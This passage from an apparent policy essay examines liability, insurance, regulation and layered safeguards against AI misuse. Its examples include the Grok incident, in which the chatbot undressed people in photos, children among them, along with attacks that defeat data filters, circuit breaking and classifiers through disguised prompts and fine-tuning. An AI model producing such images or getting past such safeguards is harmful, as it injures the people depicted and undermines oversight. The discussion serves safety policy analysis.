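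Filtering did not measurably reduce picture quality. On ordinary prompts, every model produced unsafe pictures about 1% of the time, with or without filtering. A developer that tests only with ordinary prompts would therefore wrongly conclude that filtering achieves nothing.

The share of unsafe pictures in the training data mattered more than their number. Across all prompts, a model trained on nearly 8 million pictures, 96,000 of them unsafe, produced unsafe output 20.6% of the time. The rate was 26.2% for a model trained on a collection of one million that included the same 96,000.

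The filtered model still produced many unsafe pictures, and the filter's mistakes explain only a little of this. When the researchers removed every picture that any of four detectors had flagged, the share of unsafe pictures across all prompts fell only from 16.6% to 13.6%. They suspect that the model assembles unsafe pictures from parts it learned in safe ones. The same concern applies to mixing adult content with pictures of children. A safer version of the component that interprets prompts helped more, reducing the rate to 9.6%.

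Later training can undo much of the benefit. Fine-tuning the filtered model on entirely safe pictures raised its rate from 16.6% to 25.3%, perhaps because it became better at drawing everything. The other models also got worse, so the filtered model's lead over the one trained on the most unsafe data only narrowed from 9.8 percentage points to 6.9.

Data filtering had a strong effect on nudity and sexual content but hardly any on hate and self-harm. The researchers suggest that a model needs examples to learn what a naked body looks like, whereas whether a scene humiliates somebody depends on how people interpret it. This supports using data filters for content that a detector can recognise from the picture alone.

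Child abuse images are the easiest harm to define, but they are among the hardest to test for. Friedrich and colleagues could not lawfully train on these images or evaluate them. Their results on adult sexual content make it plausible that filtering would help against child abuse images, but don't prove it. Cretu and colleagues got around the same difficulty by using a child wearing glasses as a substitute.

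### Grok

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into his social network, X. In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could get it to undress people in photographs or put them in sexual positions by typing a short request. Some of the people were children. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, for a figure of at least 23,000 abuse images of children. Another group, AI Forensics, studied 50,000 posts mentioning Grok from the week after Christmas. Computer Weekly reports that 53% of the images showed people in "minimal attire", and 81% of those people presented as women.

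Grok is a hosted model, so xAI could have used every kind of safeguard. It could have trained the model to refuse to sexualise photographs of real people, checked each picture with a classifier before posting it, and closed the accounts of people who kept asking. xAI needed no further information to recognise the pictures of children as harmful.

Whether a sexualised picture of an adult is harmful depends on consent, which the model couldn't check. But when somebody asks Grok to undress a woman in another user's post, X knows that the person asking didn't post the photo. It is very unlikely that she agreed, and a mistaken refusal only deprives somebody of one joke or one artistic experiment, so the case for refusing is nearly as strong as it is for pictures of children.

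The evidence about what was missing is less complete, because much of it comes from leaks and lawsuits. Vergnolle cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, when the chatbot had tens of millions of users. Plaintiffs in one lawsuit claim that xAI left out "industry-standard guardrails", and those in another accuse the company of training Grok on abuse images. X's own risk reports, which EU law requires the largest platforms to produce every year, are firmer evidence. X did not mention Grok in any of its three reports, and in one it rated the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item".

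Ofcom, the British regulator for online safety, opened an investigation into X on 12 January 2026. It later welcomed new measures by X (Ofcom, 2026) but kept the investigation open. On 3 February, according to Digital Policy Alert's timeline, Ofcom decided that xAI was outside its jurisdiction. The law firm Katten explains that the UK's Online Safety Act covers AI pictures that users share on a social network, but not a chatbot that interacts only with its own user, doesn't search the web and can't generate pornography. Ofcom could therefore pursue X, which spread the pictures, but not xAI, which trained the model. Ofcom announced an audit of X and Grok in February, and in October it narrowed the investigation to X's duties on illegal content, complaints and reporting. It has not announced a decision.

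In June, International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described an investigation that had found more of these images after xAI's first promises. In July, the Labour MP Jess Asato asked the High Court to make xAI build permanent safeguards into the chatbot (Stanciuc, *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*, 2026). Such an order would put the duty on the company that can change the model.

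The European Commission's investigation of X was also still open in December, but by then the EU had changed its law. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned AI systems that make realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. A separate clause bans systems that make child abuse material. In the text quoted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026), only the first ban depends on consent, so the law follows the distinction between harms that depend on context and harms that don't. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

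Providers must also have adequate technical safeguards before they sell a system in the EU. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) gives the examples of safe prompt design and abuse detection, which both work while people are using the model. Nine of the ten most popular "nudification" websites were still available in the EU a day after the ban began, according to *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026). Their operators don't want to install safeguards. *The EU ban on sexualised AI deepfake apps takes effect* (Benton, 2026) reports that the Commission has asked Apple, Google and Meta how they keep such apps off their platforms. Although those companies can't change the models, they can make the apps harder to find.

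### One answer for a vaccine researcher and an attacker

A vaccine researcher needs to know which features of a virus's surface human antibodies recognise. In *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, Wybitul (2025) uses a question like this to show how an attacker could break a forbidden request into pieces that look like ordinary science.

A data filter removes the answer for both a vaccine researcher and an attacker, and a fine-tuned model or a classifier can't check an attacker's claim to work on vaccines. Wybitul calls this kind of context untrustworthy because the user supplies it.

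In March 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that most questions an attacker would ask concern biology in general, so a model could avoid ever helping one only by refusing all bioengineering requests. They were also somewhat reassured by the difficulty of the laboratory work, but that reassurance is weaker now because models have become much better at scientific work. An attacker and a vaccine researcher may still need the same help with a failed cell culture.

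### Verifying users

Wybitul proposes getting the context from outside the conversation. The provider first sorts sensitive answers into categories, such as advanced virology, and publishes what a user must prove to receive answers in each one. While the model generates an answer, a classifier detects whether it belongs to one of these categories. If it does, the system checks whether the user has the right credentials.

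Users would need no credentials for most questions. For advanced bioengineering, chemical synthesis and cybersecurity, they would need an email address from a recognised organisation and confirmation from somebody authorised to speak for it. Specialist companies that already verify identities would check these credentials. If the classifier wasn't sure about an answer, the system would let it through and keep a record for review. The system would refuse clearly harmful requests, whoever made them.

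An example shows when this is worthwhile. Suppose 1,000 people ask the same virology question, and 10 of them are attackers. Credentials are available to 900 of them, including one attacker who works in a real laboratory. Let refusing one honest person count as a loss of 1, verifying one person as a loss of 0.1, and answering one attacker as a loss of H.

| Policy | Honest people refused | Attackers answered | Total cost |
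| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer everybody | 0 | 10 | 10H |
| Answer nobody | 990 | 0 | 990 |
| Answer verified users | 91 | 1 | 181 + H |

The total of 181 is 91 for the refusals plus 90 for the checks. Verification has the lowest total when H is between about 20 and 809. The provider should answer everybody below that range and nobody above it, where the one attacker in the laboratory is too dangerous. Verified access therefore suits serious harms better than catastrophic ones, unless the checks exclude nearly every attacker.

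The 91 honest people without credentials would include students, retired scientists, and researchers at small institutes unknown to the verifier. Many would probably live in poorer countries, where a better vaccine might do the most good. Wybitul acknowledges that the system could make access unequal, and that false positives would annoy people who did not know they needed credentials.

Verification also links a person's name to her questions. A biologist's questions can reveal her unpublished ideas, so a rival or a thief would value a record of them. The verifier could confirm that she works at a university without telling the provider who she is, but the provider would then find it harder to notice one person spreading a project over several accounts.

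A university can check who works in its laboratories much more cheaply than an AI company can, so it may be the least cost avoider for false claims of expertise. But it can't stop its staff from misusing a model's answers unless it also sees what they ask. Verified access can't work with open weights, so a developer that wants to release them has to remove the dangerous knowledge for everybody or accept that attackers will have it too.

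### Political advertising

A paragraph praising a candidate's record on schools could appear in a student's essay, a speech or a paid advertisement. Someone who objects only to AI-written advertisements can't tell from the paragraph alone whether it comes from an advertisement.

To prevent political advertisements by filtering training data, a developer would have to remove most writing about politics, and the model would then struggle to explain an election. Training the model to refuse persuasive political writing would also turn away students and speechwriters. A classifier could recognise that a paragraph favours a candidate, but not that somebody will pay to show it to voters.

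The company that sells the advertising space knows who is paying and who will see the advertisement. It has a contract with the advertiser, and it can ask whether AI wrote the text and reject the advertisement before anybody sees it. It is therefore probably the least cost avoider, unlike the platform in the wrong medicine dose example. Curl and Rozenshtein note that a platform can forbid people to use its AI tools to make political advertisements without restricting political speech in general. They also suggest that it may make sense to hold users responsible for deliberate misuse. That is easier with an advertiser than with a fraudster, because an advertiser has to pay for the space and can't easily stay anonymous.

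Over half of US states have laws that ban deceptive AI-generated campaign material or require a disclaimer on it. Federal courts have blocked the laws in California and Hawaii because they were broad enough to discourage parody and satire. In 2024, Donald Trump's presidential campaign circulated AI-generated pictures of his rival, Kamala Harris, at a communist rally and of the singer Taylor Swift as one of his supporters. The picture of Swift could be a joke between friends or a false endorsement, depending on who shares it and what they say about it. A law limited to paid advertising would allow the joke, but it would also allow false endorsements in ordinary posts, which are free to publish.

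## When the cheapest avoider has no reason to act

A fraudster who gets a chatbot to write phishing emails is the cheapest avoider, but making him pay reduces harm only if the prospect of paying changes what he does. That prospect is more likely to deter a company that buys a political advertisement, because the company has a known name, a bank account and a contract it wants to keep, and the fraudster may have none of these.

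### Users who mean harm

Suppose a fraudster expects to make $5,000 from a batch of emails, owns another $1,000, and has a 2% chance of ending up in court. He can lose at most $6,000, so his expected loss is at most $120, whether the court awards his victims $10,000 or $10 million. Prison can deter people who have no money, but the police have to find him first, and he may live in a country that won't extradite him.

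Some people would still leave responsibility with the user. Solowey, writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, criticises the FAIRR Act, a US Senate bill that would make AI providers liable when people use their tools to break securities law, unless the providers take reasonable steps to prevent it. A stockbroking firm that uses a general-purpose model has compliance staff who know the rules and what the firm is doing. Even an amateur investor can pay a lawyer to review one plan, which should cost less than a provider's programme to guard against every violation any user might commit. Solowey also expects plaintiffs to sue whoever looks richest, so AI companies would regularly pay for other people's offences.

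This is convincing for users who want to obey the law but might break it by mistake. It doesn't help with someone who knowingly commits fraud, because he has no use for legal advice, however cheap. The bill's exception for reasonable steps seems to answer part of the objection, although Solowey notes that Gary Gensler, then the chief US securities regulator, read the bill as proposing strict liability.

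If the cheapest avoider won't respond, it makes more sense to compare the parties who will. In the earlier hypothetical, a hosted model with no safeguards caused expected harm of 1,000, and a classifier reduced the total cost to 400. Making users alone liable would reduce it only to 950 if one in twenty were deterred. Calabresi's thought experiment also points to the host. Someone stuck with the loss could pay the host to screen its traffic, but couldn't usefully pay an unknown fraudster to stop, and offering to do so would attract more fraudsters.

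Making the host pay doesn't let the fraudster off, since the host can sue him if it ever finds him. Nuclear power offers a precedent. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) explain that a nuclear plant's operator is liable for harm that other people cause if its own security was inadequate, and they would hold AI companies responsible for misuse in a similar way.

The second-best avoider may have nothing to do with AI. An email provider can scan for phishing links, and a bank can delay an unusual payment. But once a model has given a user help with a dangerous virus, hardly anyone else is well placed to act, so the duty returns to the host or the developer.

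Liability for misuse can also make a host too cautious. Ramakrishnan imagines a user who asks for code that could injure a third party but is probably for something useful. To put numbers on this, suppose the answer is worth $50 to the user and his customers, earns the host 10 cents, and causes expected harm of $1. Society is better off if the host answers, but a host that pays for all the harm loses 90 cents each time and will refuse. A general subsidy wouldn't help, because the host could take the money and still refuse. A negligence rule reduces this problem, since a host with reasonable safeguards doesn't pay for the misuse that gets past them. Similarly, American courts have generally refused to hold sellers of dangerous goods such as guns strictly liable for what buyers do with them.

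### Companies that can't pay

AI companies have more to lose than a fraudster, but they can't lose more than they own. Lawyers call a person or company judgment-proof if it can't pay the damages a court could award. Once the damages exceed what a company owns, any further harm costs it nothing, so it has less reason to prevent that harm.

In Ramakrishnan's example, a developer has $5 billion in assets and a model that might cause a $200 billion catastrophe. The developer can choose among three safety regimes. In the table, the total for everyone is the cost of the regime plus the expected harm. The total for the developer assumes strict liability, so a catastrophe costs it $5 billion and no more.

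| Safety regime | Cost | Risk of catastrophe | Total for everyone | Total for the developer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | $0 | 2% | $4,000 million | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2,010 million | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1,050 million | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $400 million | $205 million |

The comprehensive regime is best for society as a whole, but the developer will choose the basic one. With these figures, it would switch to the advanced regime once its assets passed $8 billion and to the comprehensive one once they passed $37.5 billion, so it wouldn't need $200 billion to choose better.

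Ramakrishnan prefers negligence to strict liability in this situation, because a careful developer may then owe nothing. That works up to a point. If a court would accept the advanced regime as reasonable care, the developer can spend $50 million and owe nothing, which is better than the $60 million that the basic regime costs it. But it won't spend $200 million on the comprehensive regime to avoid that $60 million. A court applying the Hand formula would demand the comprehensive regime, since the extra $150 million prevents $800 million of expected harm. A developer sure of this would go back to the basic regime, because the advanced one would no longer protect it from liability. Real developers can't be sure what a jury will decide, so some would probably pay for the advanced regime and hope the jury accepts it as reasonable care.

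A company waiting for a judgment that will probably bankrupt it may behave even worse, because it has little to lose from a second disaster and a big success might save it. Ramakrishnan worries that a developer in this position would rush to build a more powerful model.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) considers which AI companies could survive a $20 billion judgment. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could have paid, since each had net assets of hundreds of billions of dollars. Smaller companies such as Mistral and Cohere probably couldn't. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic were harder to judge. Much of their value lay in software and in staff who were free to leave, so they would have had to raise the money from investors who already knew about the disaster.

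Suppose investors value a chatbot company at $1 billion, but it goes bankrupt two years later and its platform sells for $30 million. Anyone with an unpaid claim against the company would have to share that money with its other creditors. Buyers in such sales often take a business free of most old claims, so the product can stay in use after the company can no longer pay for the harm the product did.

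In the table, a company worth only $30 million would choose no safety regime, because the basic one would cost it $10 million and reduce its expected loss by $300,000.

### Compulsory insurance

Insurance can replace a possible future loss with a yearly premium. If the insurer charges less for a safer model, even a company that could never pay for a catastrophe has a reason to prevent one. But such a company won't buy the insurance voluntarily, because it would be paying to cover damages it would otherwise never have to pay. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, therefore argues that insurance helps only if the law requires it, and cites research on environmental damage in which compulsory insurance improved outcomes.

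Suppose the developer in the table has to buy $20 billion of cover, at a price equal to the insurer's expected payout. Moving from the basic regime to the advanced one costs $40 million and saves the developer $125 million in premiums and its own expected losses, so it makes the move. Moving from there to the comprehensive regime costs another $150 million and saves only $100 million, so it stops at the advanced one. The developer would adopt the comprehensive regime only if it had to buy at least $32.5 billion of cover, but Trout estimates that commercial insurers will provide one company with at most about $20 billion.

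AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests raising more money through catastrophe bonds. Investors put up the money in advance and receive regular payments from the developer, but lose their money if a defined disaster happens. A regulator could refuse to license a developer without enough of these bonds. The United States faced the same shortage of cover for nuclear power in 1957 and capped operators' liability at the most insurance the industry could get. Victims can expect quick payment, but as Kierans and colleagues point out, the cap does nothing to limit the damage.

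The calculation above also assumes that an insurer can tell a basic safety regime from an advanced one. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, doubt this because of the record of cyber insurance. Most companies didn't have to report attacks, so insurers had little data, and attackers kept changing their methods. A surge of ransomware in 2019 and 2020 took insurers by surprise, and they doubled or tripled many premiums. Insurers judged customers' security mainly by questionnaires that missed important technical details, and they set prices mostly by revenue or industry, so a company that improved its security often paid no less.

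AI could be even harder for insurers, because the victim of a cyberattack may never learn whether the attacker used a model, let alone which one. Experts also disagree about which safeguards insurers should demand. Schwarcz and Wolff expect insurers to help AI companies limit their liability without making the models much safer. For example, insurers might bring in lawyers early to keep damaging information out of court.

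Cyber insurance has done some good. According to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*, insurers' nervousness in the 2010s helped make multi-factor authentication (such as a code sent to your phone when you log in) standard. Insurers can check whether a customer has such a measure more easily than how well it works. Similarly, an insurer could probably confirm that a host runs an output classifier, but would need outside testers to find out how many jailbreaks the classifier stops.

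Many insurers currently prefer not to cover AI-related damage. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) cites an April 2026 report that US state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude such damage from business policies. Weil and Arnold (2025) also told a California policy group that insurance probably won't work without liability, because a company that isn't liable for the harm it causes has nothing to insure.

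Trout's answer is an insurance requirement that covers only catastrophes and only a few major developers. One specialised insurer, perhaps owned jointly by the developers, could employ people who understand the models and wouldn't have to compete for customers by asking fewer questions. The law would also stop a developer from meeting the requirement through an insurer it alone owns, because the risk would stay within the company.

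Even so, Trout doesn't think inability to pay is the industry's main problem. He guesses that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI wouldn't act very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash in case of an accident. The race for customers and the founders' optimism seem to him at least as important. If he is right, requiring companies to be able to pay will change their behaviour less than the table suggests.

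### Punitive damages for near misses

The law professor Gabriel Weil argues in Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* that once the likely damages are enough to bankrupt a company, it has no financial reason to care whether the harm gets any worse. He proposes that courts add punitive damages to a victim's compensation after a smaller accident that could easily have become a disaster, while the company can still pay.

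Suppose there are 50 near misses for every $200 billion catastrophe. If the courts charge $4 billion for each near miss, the charges add up to $200 billion. Under the basic regime, with its 1% risk of catastrophe, the developer has a 50% chance of a near miss and can expect to pay $2 billion. Under the comprehensive regime, it can expect to pay $200 million. When the cost of each regime is added, the developer's totals match the table's totals for everyone, so it now chooses the comprehensive regime. It also has enough money to pay the $4 billion.

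This works only if near misses become rarer in step with catastrophes and courts can recognise a near miss. It does nothing about a disaster that comes without a near miss first. Someone must also have suffered enough harm to sue, and that person's loss might be only a few thousand dollars. American courts usually reserve punitive damages for outrageous conduct, such as reckless indifference to other people's safety. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that punitive awards of ten or more times the victim's compensation would rarely be constitutional. A $4 billion award for a small accident would far exceed that ratio. A smaller award would still help, but the developer's incentive would be too weak by the same proportion.

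### A reason not to look

A developer charged $4 billion for each near miss would also have a strong reason to hide them. Ramakrishnan sees this as a problem with liability in general. If a developer tests its model and finds that it can help with a cyberattack, the results may later help a victim prove that the model caused his loss. They also show that the developer knew about the danger, which can lead to punitive damages. A developer that never ran the test has no such records, although a plaintiff can argue that it was careless not to test.

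Makers of cars and chemicals face the same temptation, but US regulators can order them to test their products and report the results. Ramakrishnan says that nothing comparable exists for AI, and the gap matters more because so much of the expertise is inside the companies that outsiders can't easily do the research a developer decides to skip.

Strict liability would only partly solve this. The victim would no longer have to prove carelessness, but proof of it would still tend to increase the damages. Strict liability could also make things worse in one respect. A host's records may show what its model did for an attacker, but if he ran an open-weight model on his own computer, the victim may never be able to prove which model he used. A developer worried about lawsuits therefore has a reason to release the weights, even though this is riskier and means giving up its classifier and records.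 Under a negligence rule, it has to weigh that advantage against the chance that a jury will find the release itself careless.

Ramakrishnan suggests several changes legislatures could make. A developer that loses a lawsuit could owe extra damages if it hadn't discovered and disclosed the incident, or hadn't hired independent investigators. After a catastrophe, the developer's directors could be personally liable for failing to hire those investigators. A developer could also face penalties for leaving out a precaution that a comparable developer used, if the precaution might have prevented the catastrophe. Under this rule, if one developer used a cheap and effective classifier, comparable developers would be under pressure to use one too.

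He doubts these changes would be enough. He wants the law to require developers to investigate and reduce their risks, and to give officials or independent experts the power to check their work before anyone is hurt. A rule that applies in advance also has the advantage of not depending on whether the company could pay for a disaster afterwards.

Schwarcz and Wolff also prefer direct regulation, and would start with reporting. They praise S.B. 53, a 2025 California law that requires large developers to report their models' risks and safeguards. The law caps penalties at $1 million, even when an incident causes more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. A fine that small will hardly deter a large developer, so the law's value depends on the information it produces. Schwarcz and Wolff think companies would know far more about which security measures work if the United States had required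 reports of cyberattacks twenty years ago.

They acknowledge that regulators, like insurers, often don't know which safeguards to require. This is a good reason for caution about ordering developers to use a particular unlearning method, but a weaker reason not to require fingerprint matching for image datasets, since matching is cheap and outsiders can check it.

### When a rule for deployers backfires

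A regulator that sets a safety standard must also decide who has to meet it. A rule aimed only at deployers can lead the developer to do less about safety. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows how this can happen, using a mathematical model of one developer and one deployer.

The developer works first and brings the product to a safety level b0. The deployer then raises it to a final level b1, or leaves it where it is. Customers pay r for each unit of final safety, and the developer receives a share d of that revenue. Each company's costs rise with the square of the work it does, with c0 and c1 setting how expensive the work is. The developer's payoff is

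d·r·b1 − c0·b0²

and the deployer's is

(1 − d)·r·b1 − c1·(b1 − b0)²

Let d = 0.5, r = 4, and c0 = c1 = 1. Each company receives 2 in revenue for every unit of final safety. The deployer's first bit of work costs almost nothing, but each further bit costs more, and after one unit the extra cost equals the extra revenue. It therefore adds 1 to whatever safety it receives. The developer can predict this, and it contributes 1 by the same calculation. Final safety is 2, and each company makes a profit of 3.

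Now suppose a regulator requires deployers to reach at least 1.8. The product is already at 2, but the rule lowers its final safety to 1.8 because it changes what happens when the developer does nothing. Before the rule, a developer that did nothing would have ended up with a product at level 1 and earned 2. Now the deployer has to raise the product to 1.8 by itself or give up the business. Raising it leaves the deployer with a payoff of only 0.36, but that is better than nothing, so it complies. The developer earns 3.6 for no work, which is more than the 3 it earned before.

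| Minimum for developer | Minimum for deployer | Developer's work | Final safety | Developer's payoff | Deployer's payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | None | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 1.8 | 0 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 1.8 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 3 | 0.55 | 3 | 5.70 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

With these figures, any minimum between 1.5 and 2 that applies only to the deployer reduces safety. Below 1.5, the developer does better by continuing to work. Above 2, safety rises because the rule requires more than the companies were already providing, but the developer still shifts most of the work to the deployer. At a minimum of 3, the deployer makes no profit.

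Requiring the developer to reach 1 as well brings final safety back to 2. Raising the minimums to 2 for the developer and 4 for the deployer doubles safety, and each company earns more than it did with no rules. The companies couldn't get there by promising each other to work harder, because once the developer had done its 2 units, the deployer would earn 5 by stopping at level 3 and only 4 by keeping its promise. If the deployer stopped at 3, the developer would be left with 2. A rule that binds both companies removes this temptation. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why companies sometimes ask for regulation.

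Holding d at 0.5 simplifies the paper's model, in which the companies negotiate their shares after the regulator announces the rules. A deployer facing the 1.8 minimum would presumably demand more than half. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak rule for the deployer backfires at any fixed split that gives each company a share. Such a rule also backfires in their example with negotiation, though safety falls only from 0.5 to 0.49.

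The effect occurs only when the required minimum is below the level of safety the market already provides. A regulator is unlikely to set the minimum that low on purpose, but could easily do so by accident when one rule covers many different products. In another of the paper's examples, a single minimum for three deployers made two of the three products less safe. A law requiring every health chatbot to check its doses against an official table, for instance, might give a developer an excuse to stop training its model to be careful about doses.

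Customers in this model pay for safety, so the model fits a pharmacy's chatbot much better than an engineered virus. If customers pay nothing for a particular kind of safety and companies don't provide it, a weak rule can't reduce it.

### Competing deployers

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, finds no backfiring in a model with one developer and several competing deployers, such as travel agencies that use the same language model to answer customers. The developer first pays for safety training. The agencies then negotiate their fees with the developer, pay for extra training of their own, and compete for customers. More safety data makes accidents cheaper, but with diminishing returns. If N is the effective amount of data, the cost of accidents for each unit an agency sells is proportional to

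1 / N^β

With β = 0.5, for example, it takes four times as much data to halve that cost.

Competition pushes the agencies to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. An agency with a safer chatbot has lower costs and can take customers from its rivals, but the rivals' losses offset part of its gain in the industry total.

The developer may spend too little. Suppose $10 million of safety training would save the agencies $15 million, and the developer expects to get half of that saving through higher fees. It would get back only $7.5 million of the $10 million, so it doesn't invest, even though the training would save more than it costs.

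In Tsoy's model, a minimum safety level for either the developer or the agencies increases investment in safety. Laufer and colleagues reached a different result, which Tsoy attributes to their simpler treatment of costs, competition and bargaining. The order of events may also matter. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the companies agree on their shares before anyone does safety work, so a developer can do nothing and keep its share. Tsoy's developer does its safety work before the negotiation, so it has less to sell if it has done nothing. Real contracts between developers and deployers could follow either order, and neither paper tests its model against company data.

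A regulator that doesn't know which model is closer to the truth could still set a minimum for the developer, because in both models the developer has reasons to do too little. It would have to be careful not to set the minimum too high, since Tsoy finds that strict rules reduce profits, which might slow the adoption of AI or drive the developer out of the market. The paper covers only fairly minor accidents, such as a chatbot giving bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, and leaves out catastrophes.

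Safety research has a similar problem on a larger scale. When a developer publishes a better way to filter data or train refusals, its competitors can use the method without paying. Even a developer that had to pay for all the harm it caused would therefore do too little of this research. A supporter of AI liability concedes, in a post published by the Institute for Law & AI, that liability alone can't solve this problem. Liability makes a company pay for the harm it causes but doesn't reward it for preventing harm from other companies' models. Public funding for the research would address that more directly.

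## When several precautions are needed together

Even if every company had a good reason to prevent harm, that wouldn't mean all of them should act. When two barges are about to collide, only one has to change course. When people on opposite banks of a river see someone drowning, only one of them has to jump in. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa (2007), in *Least-Cost Avoidance*, use cases like these, known as alternative care, to show where it makes sense to search for a single least cost avoider. One party's precaution is enough and a second would be wasted, so the law should get the party with the lower cost to act.

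In joint care cases, the best result requires precautions from several parties. For example, a detector that flags suicidal messages and a planned response to those messages each do little good without the other.

Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa call care joint if more of one precaution makes the other more productive, and alternative if it makes the other less productive. By that definition, most AI safeguards are alternative, because refusal training leaves a classifier with less to catch. But they are imperfect substitutes because each misses something, so using both may still be best. When it is, looking for a single least cost avoider causes the same problem as it does with joint care.

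A court can build the single-avoider approach into an ordinary negligence rule by requiring care only from the cheapest avoider. In the earlier comparison of single measures, the classifier came out best for the hosted model. If a court therefore required only the classifier, it would fail to prevent the harm that the classifier misses but refusal training could have stopped.

### Adding one measure at a time

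A better rule is to add a measure only if it prevents more harm than it costs, given the measures already in place. In other words, add it if

cost of the measure < harm still getting through × share of that harm the measure stops

In the earlier hypothetical, expected harm was 1,000. Filtering cost 120 and stopped 50% of it, refusal training cost 40 and stopped 40%, and a classifier cost 100 and stopped 70%. Suppose the measures fail independently, so a request that gets past one is no more likely than any other to get past the next. We can then multiply the shares of harm that each lets through. The classifier lets through 30% and refusal training 60%, so together they let through 18%.

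| Measures | Cost | Harm getting through | Total if 1,000 is at stake | Total if 10,000 is at stake |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classifier | 100 | 30% | 400 | 3,100 |
| Classifier and refusal training | 140 | 18% | 320 | 1,940 |
| Classifier and filter | 220 | 15% | 370 | 1,720 |
| All three | 260 | 9% | 350 | 1,160 |

If the harm without any safeguards would be 1,000, the best choice is to use the classifier and refusal training together. Adding the filter would cost 120 and prevent only another 90 of harm. Used alone, the filter would prevent 500, but a plaintiff who proved that it halves the harm would not have shown that a developer already using the other two safeguards should have added it.

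With 10,000 at stake, the filter prevents another 900 in harm for the same 120, so it is clearly worth adding. It breaks even when about 1,333 is at stake. This is one reason to expect more layers of protection against engineered viruses than against bad poetry or even most fraud.

A company can choose the wrong set of safeguards because of the order in which it adds them. Suppose a developer with 1,000 at stake starts with filtering and refusal training, which brings the combined cost of precautions and remaining harm to 460. Adding a classifier passes the test, since it prevents 210 of harm for 100 and lowers the total to 350. But with the classifier in place, the filter prevents less harm than it costs. The developer should keep the filter on this model, because it has already paid for it, but leave it out of the next one. A company should therefore recheck its old safeguards whenever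 it adds a new one.

For an open-weight model, the classifier stops nothing, the filter stops 45% and refusal training stops 10%. With the filter alone, the combined cost of harm and precautions is 670. Adding refusal training prevents another 55 in harm at a cost of 40, which lowers the total to 655, so even a weak safeguard can be worth having if it is cheap. But the gain disappears if the people who retrain the model to get around the filter remove its refusals at the same time.

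Independence matters just as much for the hosted model. A disguised request that gets past the classifier may also get past the model's refusal training. If refusal training stops only 10% of what the classifier misses, the pair leaves 270 of harm and totals 410, slightly worse than the classifier alone at 400. Refusal training has to stop just over 13% of the classifier's misses to be worth adding. Testing each safeguard separately can't show whether it does, so the developer has to collect the attacks that beat the classifier and measure how many the model refuses.

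### Do safeguards fail together?

Safety engineers compare layers of protection to slices of Swiss cheese, whose holes rarely line up. The comparison works well for accidents, but an attacker will look for a place where the holes do line up.

O'Brien and colleagues compared data filtering with circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's processing of a subject. Circuit breaking held up better when a prompt included 16 sample questions with their answers, but filtering was more resistant, on average, to automatically generated text designed to draw out knowledge of the subject.

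Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it more resistant to the sample questions and to direct interference with its activations. It may also have helped slightly against fine-tuning on the forbidden subject. So when researchers used one kind of attack at a time, each safeguard made up for some of the other's weaknesses. None of the defences, alone or together, withstood the attack mentioned earlier, which fine-tuned the model and also supplied the missing information.

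How many attacks get past two safeguards together depends on the methods attackers use. In a simplified example, half of the attackers use a method that only the filter stops, and the other half use one that only circuit breaking stops, so each safeguard stops 50% of attacks. If the failures were independent, 25% of attacks would get past both. Instead, none do until the attackers learn to combine the two methods, and then all attacks do.

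For a hosted model, the provider can often prevent the combined attack by not letting customers fine-tune. It can also choose safeguards that rely on different information. A training-data filter acts months before anyone writes a prompt, so disguising the prompt doesn't affect whether the filter worked. Refusal training and an input classifier both respond to the words of the prompt, so they seem more likely to fail together. But the probe and classifier in Anthropic's newer system also examine the same exchange, and they tend to make different mistakes. A developer should therefore have testers attack the whole system, rather than rely on reasoning alone to predict whether its safeguards will fail together.

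### An AI firm and an expert who checks its answers

People can provide a layer of protection too. A company can make its model give false answers less often, and a doctor or lawyer can check the answers before relying on them. Curl and Rozenshtein quote Price and Cohen's view that when medical AI causes harm, neither the developer nor the hospital is quite in a position to be the least cost avoider.

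De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, analyse this problem with a mathematical model of one AI firm and one expert. Suppose the expert is a surgeon deciding whether to operate. Operating is worth 4 to her, but it goes wrong for 30% of patients, causing a loss of 20 to the patient and 4 to her reputation. With no further information she shouldn't operate, because the expected loss of 7.2 (30% of 24) exceeds the gain of 4.

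The surgeon can ask an AI system whether the operation will go well. If the system works reliably, it gives the right answer. If it hallucinates, its answer is no better than a coin toss. Checking the answer costs her 0.2 and exposes 80% of hallucinations. The firm can pay to make the system more reliable, but she can't see whether it has done so.

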